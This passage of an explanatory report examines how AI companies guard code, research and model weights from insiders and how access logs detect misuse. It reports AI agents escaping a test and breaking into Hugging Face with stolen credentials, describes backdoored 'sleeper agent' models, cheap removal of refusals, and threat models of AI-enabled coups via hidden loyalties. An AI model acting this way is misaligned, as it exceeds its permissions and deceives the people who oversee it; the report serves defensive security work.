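User approval does best of the controls in the table, but consumer AI products offer it least. Companies can't rely on it for abuse review, but they could require it for support and ask users to opt in before people rate their chats, though they would lose some training data by asking. For abuse review, the closest substitute is an approver outside the investigating team. TikTok's audit team is a good argument for choosing an approver who doesn't report to the executive who wants the answer.

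## Employee access to code, research and model weights

Employees of an AI company can use their access to source code, unpublished research, unreleased models and model weights to do serious damage, even if they never open a customer's conversation. Many of them need at least some of this access every day.

### What each kind of access allows

A shared code repository contains the programs that train and run the models. A competitor with a copy could save months of engineering, and an attacker could search it for passwords and flaws. Research notes are much smaller but can be more valuable, because a single page listing the training methods that worked and those that failed can save a rival from running the experiments. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions.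 The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

Staff usually use a new model before customers do. A dishonest employee could use it to look for flaws in other companies' software while the defenders still have only the older model. Some researchers also use "helpful-only" versions, which are trained to follow instructions but not to refuse dangerous ones. They need these versions to measure how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon if its safeguards failed. An employee may get a model that refuses almost nothing by joining a team that uses one, while an outside security firm must pass OpenAI's vetting to get fewer refusals in one field.

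Stolen model weights do the most lasting harm. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on the message board 4chan. Someone who has a model's weights can also soon train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Later that year Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all refusals from Llama 2, Meta's next model, for less than $200.

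The right to change a model can be as dangerous as the right to copy it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by xAI (now SpaceXSI), began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had got around the company's review process and changed the chatbot's standing instructions without authorisation. Users noticed quickly because the answers were absurd. A change to the training data could be much harder to spot. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour from their largest models.

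### One repository for most of the code

A November 2026 Reuters investigation, republished by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), described how widely OpenAI's staff could read its internal work. Its main sources, five people familiar with the company's practices, said that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

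Some OpenAI employees began raising security concerns with the company's leaders and board before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Several came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain the model weights or all of its code. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive research, and one of the five sources confirmed this. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026), the sources said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of the internal environments where it tests models. OpenAI said its internal tools now get regular reviews.

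Both descriptions could be true. OpenAI may have restricted access to the weights and its most sensitive projects while leaving a lot of useful engineering open to everyone who writes code. Former employees may also be describing the company as it was when they left.

A single repository doesn't have to be open to everyone. Google has long kept most of its code in one place so that engineers can reuse each other's work and fix a fault everywhere at once, but it can restrict particular files, such as those with business-critical algorithms. Reuters reported that OpenAI's repository was so dense and complicated that some would-be attackers may have given up. AI agents can now search it for them, so the same permissions take less effort to use, as with the forgotten personnel file in the earlier example.

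In August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security, one source told Reuters. (EconoTimes reported "product" engineers.) The reassignment came a month after OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test and broken into another company's servers, so it may have had more to do with that than with the risk from employees. On 2 November OpenAI announced that outside researchers would join its next round of security work and that it would more than quadruple its rewards for finding critical flaws.

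### The recorder in the conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked for OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* describes him as a product team engineer. The law presumes him innocent, and most of the details come from an FBI agent's affidavit.

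Alfozan was not authorized to enter the room or join its meetings, which often dealt with unpublished research, product plans and relations with governments. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that about six weeks before the discovery, he allegedly asked OpenAI's internal productivity agent which meeting rooms held six or more people and where staff usually met outside partners. AsiaOne adds that he allegedly used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A Saudi royal he was regularly in contact with had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

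An assistant arranging a visit might ask the same questions. It isn't clear whose permissions the tool had inherited, but even if it used only Alfozan's, it could have saved him a long search through calendars and documents. Fortune asked OpenAI whether anything had alerted the company to these questions before it found the recorder, but OpenAI had not answered by the time Fortune published Gioino's article.

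The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, by Gioino's count of the dates in the affidavit. OpenAI said it used its own models to study the device and trace it to a particular employee. It then put a camera in the room, which recorded Alfozan looking behind the television on 5 October. The same day he left a bag in a printer room. Security staff found his wallet, identification and a second recording board in the bag, and removed the board. He later sent the company a list of missing items that included cash and headphones but not the board. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

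OpenAI said it had so far seen no sign that the arrested employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). This is reassuring, but the statement was early and addressed only improper access, and an engineer would presumably have had some access to code for his work. It also didn't cover what people said in the room. Investigators couldn't recover or decrypt any files from the recorder's memory card, so nobody has shown that the device recorded a conversation.

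Alfozan faces a single charge under the federal Wiretap Act, for intercepting speech, which carries up to five years in prison. The charge doesn't allege spying, but officials presented the arrest as a defence of American technology from foreign threats. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported that Judge Alex Tse first ordered him held as a flight risk. On 24 November Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

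Alfozan's lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume the investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). On 25 November they asked the court to revoke his release, citing his contacts with Saudi officials. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that a hearing would take place on 3 December.

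If the allegations are true, OpenAI's booking rules stopped Alfozan from reserving the room but not from entering it. Repository permissions don't protect secrets that executives discuss near an unlocked television, so companies have to cover meeting rooms and repositories in the same access system.

### Copied files at Google and xAI

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. From May 2022 he copied text from confidential files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. Prosecutors said this method helped him avoid immediate detection. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Meanwhile he became chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge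 at a Google building, which made it look as if he was at work.

Google questioned Ding in December 2023 about a more recent upload. He said he had wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Weeks later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a start-up's chief executive. Google searched his earlier network activity only after learning this, and found the uploads that had begun about 19 months before. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

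In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers. It alleged that he copied confidential files to a personal device in July, after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI shares. It also alleged that he then renamed files and deleted records to hide the copying. xAI said it found the copying during a routine review of security logs and that Li had admitted taking files. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI also sued OpenAI, but in February 2026 the judge dismissed the first version of that complaint because it described no misconduct by OpenAI itself.

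A jury has considered the evidence against Ding, but the claims against Li remain allegations. Both employees had legitimate access to at least some of the files, so narrower permissions would have helped protect only the files outside their own work. Both cases also involve an employee preparing to work elsewhere. Many companies monitor outgoing data more closely after an employee resigns, but Li allegedly copied the files three days before he resigned, and Ding began uploading files more than a year and a half before he did.

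### When sharing is a warning

In early October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

The dispute goes back to OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and made Korbak the technical contact. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking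 to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI reasoning open to monitoring, and the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight committees that they had followed the working norms of the time. They wrote that if OpenAI now dismisses people for conduct that was normal a month earlier, everyone there "is left guessing where the line is".

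OpenAI hasn't published what the researchers shared, so outsiders can't judge whether it broke a rule. Their good intentions don't settle the matter, since a well-meant document can still help a competitor. But OpenAI's case depends on the policies having been clear, and OpenAI itself had asked one of the three to work with an outside investigator.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024 with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had warned its board about weak security against foreign spies. It fired him for an alleged leak. He said the allegation concerned a safety planning document that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after checking it for sensitive material. OpenAI said it did not fire him because of his warning to the board.

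The recipient and purpose clearly distinguish the researchers' conduct from Ding's. Software that monitors outgoing data may not identify either, and could flag a note to METR just as it flags an upload to a private account. A company that wants both confidentiality and outside scrutiny therefore needs to decide in advance and in writing which outsiders may receive which material. It also needs someone who can approve urgent exceptions and doesn't run the project being criticized. Whistleblower law, which a later section covers, protects some disclosures that no employer would approve.

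A company can also fail to act on its employees' warnings. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the Hugging Face attack. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time.

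### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used framework for protecting model weights comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) describes 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing an employee, exploiting a software flaw and walking out with a disk. It also defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it would probably stop.

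| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
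| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND recommended that companies keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, give fewer people access, and set up a programme specifically for insider threats. It thought SL5 was out of reach at the time and would need government help.

AI companies have since adopted parts of this. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's levels to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4, including two-person authorisation for access to weights. Shortly before, it had amended its policy so that the security standard behind these controls no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The change left a gap, because RAND counts insiders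 as a threat from its third level up, though Anthropic may simply have been honest about what it could achieve.

The levels also cover only weights, so a company could protect its weights well enough to stop a foreign intelligence service and still discuss its training methods in a Slack channel that a thousand people can read.

### Two people to open the lock

Two-person authorisation means nobody can copy or move weights alone. An engineer who needs them on a new cluster submits a request stating the model, the destination and the reason. A second authorised person checks it, and the system then carries out that one operation. Ideally, neither person receives a copy they could put on a laptop.

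Some invented numbers show how much this can help. Suppose 200 people can reach the weights, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance in a given year of trying to steal them or losing control of their account. With no second approver, one such person is enough:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

If a theft needs two such people, the chance falls to

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ − 200 × 0.001 × 0.999¹⁹⁹ ≈ 1.7%

Cutting the group from 200 people to 20 without adding a second approver lowers the chance to about 2.0%, almost the same improvement. Doing both lowers it to roughly 0.02%. Removing people who don't need access is therefore a good first step, particularly since the 1.7% figure is far too low if approvers sign requests without reading them closely.

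The requirement that two people approve access to model weights also has to cover the people who maintain the approval system. Otherwise, an infrastructure administrator who can switch that system off, or restore the weights from a backup outside it, can get the weights without a second person's approval.

### Limits on outgoing data

Weights have one helpful property, which is that they are large. Take a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, or one terabyte. Suppose the servers that run it send users 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token. That is 0.4 megabytes a second. If the company caps outgoing traffic at twice that rate, a thief who uses all the spare capacity needs

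10¹² ÷ 400,000 = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A month gives security staff a reasonable chance to notice. The company still needs a faster route to move weights between its own data centres, and two-person authorisation matters most on that route.

The same cap does not protect research notes. A long, 100-kilobyte memo would get through in a quarter of a second, and an employee can remember the important part anyway. So a company can protect weights mainly with technical limits, but it has to protect ideas more by restricting who learns them.

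### Compartments and internal logs

Compartments restrict a project's code, documents and meetings to named people. OpenAI has used them for years in some form. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI used "tents", under which staff could discuss a sensitive project only with colleagues who had also been admitted to it. According to the report, OpenAI also kept some technology on offline computers and blocked internet connections unless somebody had approved them. This supports OpenAI's reply to Reuters that it treats its most sensitive work differently from the main repository.

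Compartmentalizing access by project limits what one employee can steal, but it also limits who can notice a mistake, because a safety researcher outside the project can't object to a test they have never heard of. Companies can reduce this problem by giving a few safety and security staff access across compartments, though this makes those employees' accounts unusually attractive targets for theft.

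Access limits on unreleased models have to cover using them as well as copying them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argued that companies need explicit rules on who may use a model internally and for what, because most safeguards and outside attention come only with public release. A sensible rule would keep the ordinary safeguards on for most staff and grant access to the helpful-only version for a stated experiment, until a set date. The company would log every prompt, including those sent by researchers' own programs.

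Such logs also cover agents. An agent running an experiment overnight may have the same access to code and computing power as its researcher. The Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI's own testing, so a log that records only what people type would have missed most of it.

### What the controls cost

Security controls slow research down. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the leading companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security". According to EconoTimes, Reuters' sources said extra controls take engineering time, and Reuters also reported that open internal research helps AI companies recruit and come up with ideas.

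The cost depends heavily on which asset the company restricts. Suppose 1,000 researchers each lose 20 minutes a day waiting for permission to read code:

1,000 × 20 ÷ 60 ≈ 333 hours a day

This is the working time of about 42 people. If only 50 people need to handle weights directly and each loses an hour a day, the company loses 50 hours a day, or about six people's work. Most researchers can run experiments through an interface that never gives them the weights as a file, so strict rules on direct access to weights delay relatively few of them.

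The calculation leaves out the effects that are hardest to measure. Two teams in separate compartments may solve the same problem twice, or one may never see a result from the other that would have helped it. But a company that loses its methods to a rival has paid for research that both can use. Although requiring two people to approve access to every file would be unreasonable, the calculation suggests that a company should have this requirement for its weights.

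### Could a few insiders seize power?

Ding took what he stole to somebody else, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers insiders who stay at their company and use its models to take control of a country. These insiders might be the company's leaders, perhaps working with politicians or military officers.

Their argument starts from the fact that seizing power has always required many people's help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and either group can refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could replace much of that help. The paper describes three ways this could happen:

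- **Open loyalty.** A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer only to the leader.
- **Hidden loyalty.** Insiders train a model to serve them secretly. Governments and armies then adopt it, and it passes the same loyalty on to the models it helps build.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group has sole use of a much stronger model and applies it to hacking, weapons design and political strategy before anyone else has a comparable one.

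Access controls affect whether a few people can get exclusive use of a company's AI models. If three executives can run a helpful-only model on most of the company's computers without any logging, they have in effect a large expert workforce, without the risk that employees will resign or go to the press.

One objection is that competitors are usually close behind, so a single company's advantage wouldn't last. Davidson and colleagues reply that once AI does most AI research, a lead of a few months could grow quickly because the leading company would also improve faster. That is possible, but it depends on how well the leader can keep its new methods secret, and the leaks described in this section are a small reason to doubt that it could.

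Another objection is that a model can plan a coup, but people still have to hold the parliament building. This seems a strong objection to the concern that exclusive access alone could enable a coup, at least until armies rely on autonomous weapons. It is weaker against the concern about hidden loyalty, because the army itself would install the compromised system.

Employees might also notice misuse and refuse to take part. The cases of the three researchers who lost their jobs at OpenAI, and the two who emailed its executives, suggest that some staff will speak up despite the personal risk. But they can only report what they can see, so the usual security advice to limit access reduces the number of potential witnesses as well as potential thieves. Sharing the strongest models more widely, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, would spread power but give criminals and foreign agents more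 accounts to target.

The best solution is probably to separate the right to use a model from the right to see how others use it. For example, twenty people could run an unrestricted model while a different group, including some outsiders, could read the log of their requests. Davidson and colleagues also want companies to train internal models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and to test models for hidden loyalties.

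Nobody has attempted such a coup, and the argument depends on models being considerably more capable and more widely deployed than those involved in any case here. Its probability is difficult to estimate. But the simpler precautions, such as requiring a second approver for helpful-only models and keeping complete logs of their use, would also have hindered an ordinary thief. These precautions work against senior insiders only if senior insiders are subject to them too. For example, logging a chief executive's prompts offers little protection if the chief executive can dismiss the person who reads the logs.

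## Access logs and the detection of misuse

Access logs don't help detect misuse if nobody reviews them. *Detecting and Investigating Unauthorized Access to Electronic Health Records*, a case study from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes a scheme to disclose patients' information. The scheme ran for three years because the hospital didn't monitor which records its employees opened. Once officials had signs of the scheme, they used the hospital's access log to help secure guilty pleas.

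Most of the measured evidence on detecting misuse through access logs comes from hospitals. They have thousands of staff who can open sensitive records, and US law requires them to log who opened a patient's record, when, and what they did, as *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes.

### What to record

*Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) studied a typical access log from the University of Michigan's hospital system. Each entry had a time, a user, a patient and a code for the action, such as viewing lab results. A patient could learn from the log that a particular radiologist had opened her record, but not why.

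An AI platform's log should include the reason for each access, preferably as a ticket number that software can look up, and the name of anyone who approved it. If an AI agent opened the conversation, the entry should name both the agent and the person it was working for. The log also has to show how much someone read. An engineer's single database query can return a million conversations, and an entry that records only "ran a query" doesn't distinguish that from opening one.

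The access log is sensitive because it shows which users the company has been investigating. It needs its own access limits and shouldn't contain copies of users' conversations.

### Protecting the log from the people it covers

The simplest way to stop administrators from erasing evidence of their own misuse is to send each log entry immediately to a system they can't log in to, run by people who don't report to them. Append-only storage also helps, because it allows new entries but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones until a set date.

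A hash chain makes changes visible. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data. *QCIVET* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

A toy hash chain that is easy to check by hand starts from 0. Each step multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of the conversation that someone opened, and keeps the last three digits.

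| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Priya opens conversation 114 | 7 × 0 + 114 = 114 | 114 |
| Sam opens conversation 872 | 7 × 114 + 872 = 1,670 | 670 |
| Priya opens conversation 115 | 7 × 670 + 115 = 4,805 | 805 |

Suppose Sam had no business in conversation 872 and changes the entry to 412, for which he had a ticket. The second line now gives 210 instead of 670, and a program that recalculates the chain reports the mismatch. If Sam also replaces 670 with 210, the third line gives 585 instead of 805. (Sam could fool this toy by writing 1,872, which leaves the hash at 670. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same hash.)

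If Sam controls the whole log, he can recalculate every hash after his change and produce a valid chain. He can also cut entries off the end, because the first two lines of the table are a valid chain by themselves. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log of this kind, acknowledges both weaknesses. The remedy is to have someone outside Sam's control hold the latest hash and the entry count, here 805 and 3.

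Who should hold the log hashes depends on who might be in dispute. An internal audit team is enough if the company is only worried about an employee tampering with the logs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Amazon's CloudTrail service protects its logs with hashes but still requires customers to trust Amazon, which is little help to a customer whose dispute is with Amazon. An AI company could send its customers the latest hash every day or post it to a public log. This would cost almost nothing and would not reveal any conversations.

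A hash chain can't detect an event that never reached the log or a false reason that Sam typed at the time. An administrator who switches off logging for an hour leaves a valid chain with an hour missing, so the outside system should raise an alarm when entries stop arriving.

### Access reviews

In an access review, managers confirm or remove each team member's access rights, often every three or six months. Companies use these reviews to find rights that people no longer need, such as Facebook's leftover test access.

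Reviewing access rights is also tedious. A manager with 12 staff who each hold 40 rights has 480 decisions to make. At ten seconds each, the review takes 80 minutes, and ten seconds isn't long enough to work out what a right such as "prod-reader-2" allows. Managers are tempted to confirm everything, because people complain only when they lose a right.

The access log can make the review more useful. If software uses the log to mark for removal all rights that nobody has used since the last review, the manager has to justify keeping each one. Emergency rights need an exception, since they may go unused for years.

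Access reviews work badly for people who change jobs often. Fabbri and LeFevre note that medical students and junior doctors can move departments as often as once a week, so a quarterly review could be a dozen moves behind. Hospitals respond by giving many more people access to a record than have a reason to open it, and rely on access logs to catch abuse. An AI company has less need for such broad access because a patient may die while a doctor waits for permission, whereas staff can usually wait ten minutes to open a user's chat.

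### What random checks catch

If a company checks a random share *q* of all accesses, the probability of catching at least one of *k* improper ones is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

With *q* at 2%, that gives

ten improper accesses: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

a hundred improper accesses: 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Random checks are therefore quite good at catching habitual snoopers but poor at catching someone who looks once. A support agent who opens a former partner's conversation once has a 98% chance of going undetected. An engineer who copies the model weights once has the same chance, so a company should check every export of weights, which should be rare enough to make this practical.

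The formula holds only if checkers recognise every improper access they review. If they recognise only half, the effective rate is 1%, and the chance of catching at least one of a hundred improper accesses falls from 87% to about 63%. Checking 2% of a million monthly accesses also requires 20,000 checks a month. At two minutes each, they take about 667 hours, which is full-time work for four people.

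One flagged access can be enough to uncover the rest of an employee's misuse, because investigators can then search the log for everything else the employee opened. AAPC's *Case study how to handle employee snooping HIPAA breaches* describes an audit that first found that a pharmacist had opened 14 patients' records. A wider search identified 844 patients whose records the pharmacist may have opened without a work reason over about a year.

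### Why most alarms are false

Software can examine every access instead of a sample, but then false alarms become the problem. Suppose staff make a million accesses a month, of which 100 are improper. A detector catches 90% of the improper ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

true alerts: 0.90 × 100 = 90

false alerts: 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

If a detector catches 90 of 100 improper accesses and raises 10,000 false alerts, fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. Catching the other ten accesses would add only ten true alerts, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would remove 5,000 false ones. For the people who have to read the alerts, the false-alarm rate therefore matters more than the share of threats caught, which sellers of such software tend to advertise.

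A required reason helps because software can check it against other records before anyone looks. Suppose it can match 94% of the proper accesses to a ticket or similar record, along with 20 of the improper ones, whose authors invented a ticket or happened to have one. The company runs the detector only on the accesses left over:

true alerts: 0.90 × 80 = 72

false alerts: 0.01 × 0.06 × 999,900 ≈ 600

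About one alert in nine now identifies an improper access, but 18 more improper accesses go undetected. The true improvement would probably be smaller, because accesses without a matching ticket are likely to be unusual in other ways and so set off more false alarms.

### Finding the reason in other records

Fabbri and LeFevre studied one week of the Michigan log, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. Making doctors type a reason for each access would have been a burden, so they looked for reasons in the hospital's other data. For example, if Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, that explains why he opened her record. They could explain over 94% of accesses this way.

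That figure overstates how many accesses can be explained, because it counts an earlier access by the same person as an explanation. If someone snoops on a neighbour's record on Monday, opening it again on Tuesday counts as explained. When Fabbri and LeFevre looked only at first accesses, direct links such as an appointment with the doctor who opened the record explained about 11%. Nurses and radiologists rarely have appointments in their own names. The share rose to about 73% when they added medication, laboratory and radiology orders, and groups of staff who tend to open the same patients' records.

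The groups explain why a nurse opened the record of a doctor's patient, but they would also explain access by a nurse in the same clinic who was merely curious. Fabbri and LeFevre tested for wrong explanations by adding fake accesses that paired staff and patients at random. Real snoopers don't choose patients at random, so the test probably made the method look safer than it is.

A support team at an AI company could use the same idea, with tickets instead of appointments. A ticket that the customer opened is much better evidence than one the agent opened.

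### The trial of warning e-mails

Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (JAMA Network Open, 2022), tested whether warning employees after detection reduces misuse. From January to July 2018, monitoring software at a large American academic hospital flagged 444 employees who had opened the records of patients they weren't treating. The hospital chose 219 of them at random and emailed them on the night each was flagged. It told them that it had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose, and that this violated privacy. The other 225 received no email, and the hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

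| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further improper accesses | 4 | 326 |

The warning cut the share of repeat offenders by about 95%. The hospital later confirmed that all the accesses were real violations, so false alarms don't explain the difference.

The result warrants some caution. The title calls the trial "nonrandomized", although the text describes random selection. The methods section also mentions an irrelevant comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, presumably from another study. Culbertson is the chief executive of Protenus, which advertised the result in a press release. The trial covered one hospital and relied on the same monitoring to detect both first and repeat offences, so it would have missed a warned employee who asked a colleague to look instead. But the difference between 2% and 40%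 is too large for these problems to explain easily.

Among employees who received no warning, 313 of the 326 repeat violations involved the same patient as the employee's first violation. Most of these employees seem to have kept returning to one person's record, perhaps a relative's or a colleague's. A system that accepted earlier access as an explanation for later access, as Fabbri and LeFevre's did, would have flagged none of the 313.

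### How far the hospital results carry over

The e-mail result probably applies to curious employees anywhere, because people who had thought nobody was watching stopped snooping when they learned otherwise. An AI company could send the same message with almost no effort, but would have to word it as a question if its detector produced many false alarms.

A warning e-mail probably wouldn't deter someone working for a foreign government or a competitor. Such a person has already accepted greater risks than receiving one, and the warning would prompt them to be more careful or leave the country, as Twitter's Alzabarah did. When access to weights or research looks suspicious, the company should investigate before it alerts the employee.

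Hospital staff often know the people whose records they open, so software can look for a shared surname or address. Most of an AI platform's users are strangers to its staff, which may make snooping on acquaintances rarer but leaves fewer clues when it happens. Far fewer people need to read conversations at an AI company than need to read records at a hospital, so a much larger share of accesses should have a matching ticket. The hospital studies concern reading records, not copying them, so they offer little guidance on stolen code.

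### AI models that read logs

Language models can read an employee's whole day of activity across several systems and explain what looks odd, which fixed rules do badly. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, where it reduced the number of log samples that security staff had to analyse by about 90%. That figure doesn't measure how many threats the system missed. In the paper's tests on invented company logs, one model wrongly flagged 2% of harmless activity and another, given the same prompt, flagged 64%. Even a 2% rate would mean about 20,000 false alerts in the million-access example.

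Tests of misuse detection often make the task too easy by including far more misuse than real logs contain. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 sorted 98 of 100 network alerts correctly and raised no false alarms. But only 50 of those alerts were harmless, and a model with a false-alarm rate of nearly 6% would have about a 5% chance of classifying all 50 correctly.

In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026) report that their best setup for insider threats found 94% of the malicious stretches of activity, but only 49% of its alerts were correct. Flagging everything would have been right 46% of the time, because 46% of the test material was malicious. The system wrongly flagged about 86% of the harmless activity, a rate calculated here from the paper's figures. Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that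 the share of correct alerts would be lower on realistic logs.

Investigators can detect misuse and still accuse the wrong person. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten models on 51 simulated days at an invented company. In one incident, an employee named Jax phoned a colleague, Chris, to trick him, and then logged in to Chris's account. All ten models connected the call to the login, but eight still treated Chris as a suspect. Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared him because the strange session came from an unfamiliar device on a home connection while Chris's usual work continued on his own device. A stolen support password creates the same ambiguity, which is why a log should record the device and network as well as the account name.

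*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports the most relevant test for an AI company, a simulation modelled on what Google has published about its systems. The 26 types of attack include theft of model weights, emergency access when there is no emergency, and a second approver who agrees within seconds. Conventional software raised the alerts, and a language model then decided which ones people should see. The model removed about 90% of the false alarms. However, of the 39 attacks that the software had detected, Gemini 4 discarded every alert for 12, and a smaller Gemini model discarded every alert for 17.

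Canale got much better results by limiting what the model could decide. The riskiest alerts went straight to people, and the model could close the others only if it was highly confident that the activity was harmless. In three simulated runs with Gemini 4, this system found 127 of 209 attacks, with about six false alarms a day. Only 25 of the 127 depended on the model's judgement, and it dismissed none of them. In three further runs, it dismissed four of the 23 attacks that depended on its judgement.

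The system found only 17% of attacks of the types Canale had held back while tuning it. In a separate test of a related system, making the simulated company ten times larger roughly halved the share of attacks found at ten false alarms a day. There was ten times as much harmless activity to sort through but no more analyst time, which was a tighter limit than computing power.

An AI company should therefore use a model to sort and explain alerts, but not let it dismiss the serious ones. The models in these tests will soon be out of date. Better ones should make fewer mistakes, but they will still have to find a hundred improper accesses among a million.

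### When misuse looks like work

A detector flags behaviour that doesn't fit an employee's job, so it works badly when the job appears to permit everything. *More than decade-long snooping of patient records finally brought to light* (Grady, 2021) describes a care coordinator at Aultman, an Ohio health system, who needed access to patient records for work. Between September 2009 and April 2021, this employee may have opened the records of more than 7,000 patients without a work reason.

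At one access per patient, a 2% random check would have included about 140 of those accesses, but a checker would have seen each one as a care coordinator opening a patient's record. Software that learns each employee's normal behaviour could also miss the misuse, because snooping that began in an employee's first month would be part of the normal pattern. Companies can't make up for careless permissions by buying better detection software. Narrower rights would have blocked some of the accesses and made the attempts stand out.

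### What monitoring costs employees

Even accurate monitoring harms some innocent people. In Flynt's simulation, the best models flagged one of 48 innocent employees before any misconduct had begun, and the worst flagged 39. At the lower rate, a company of 5,000 would flag about 104 people. If their managers hear about the flags, some will remain under suspicion after the security team has cleared them.

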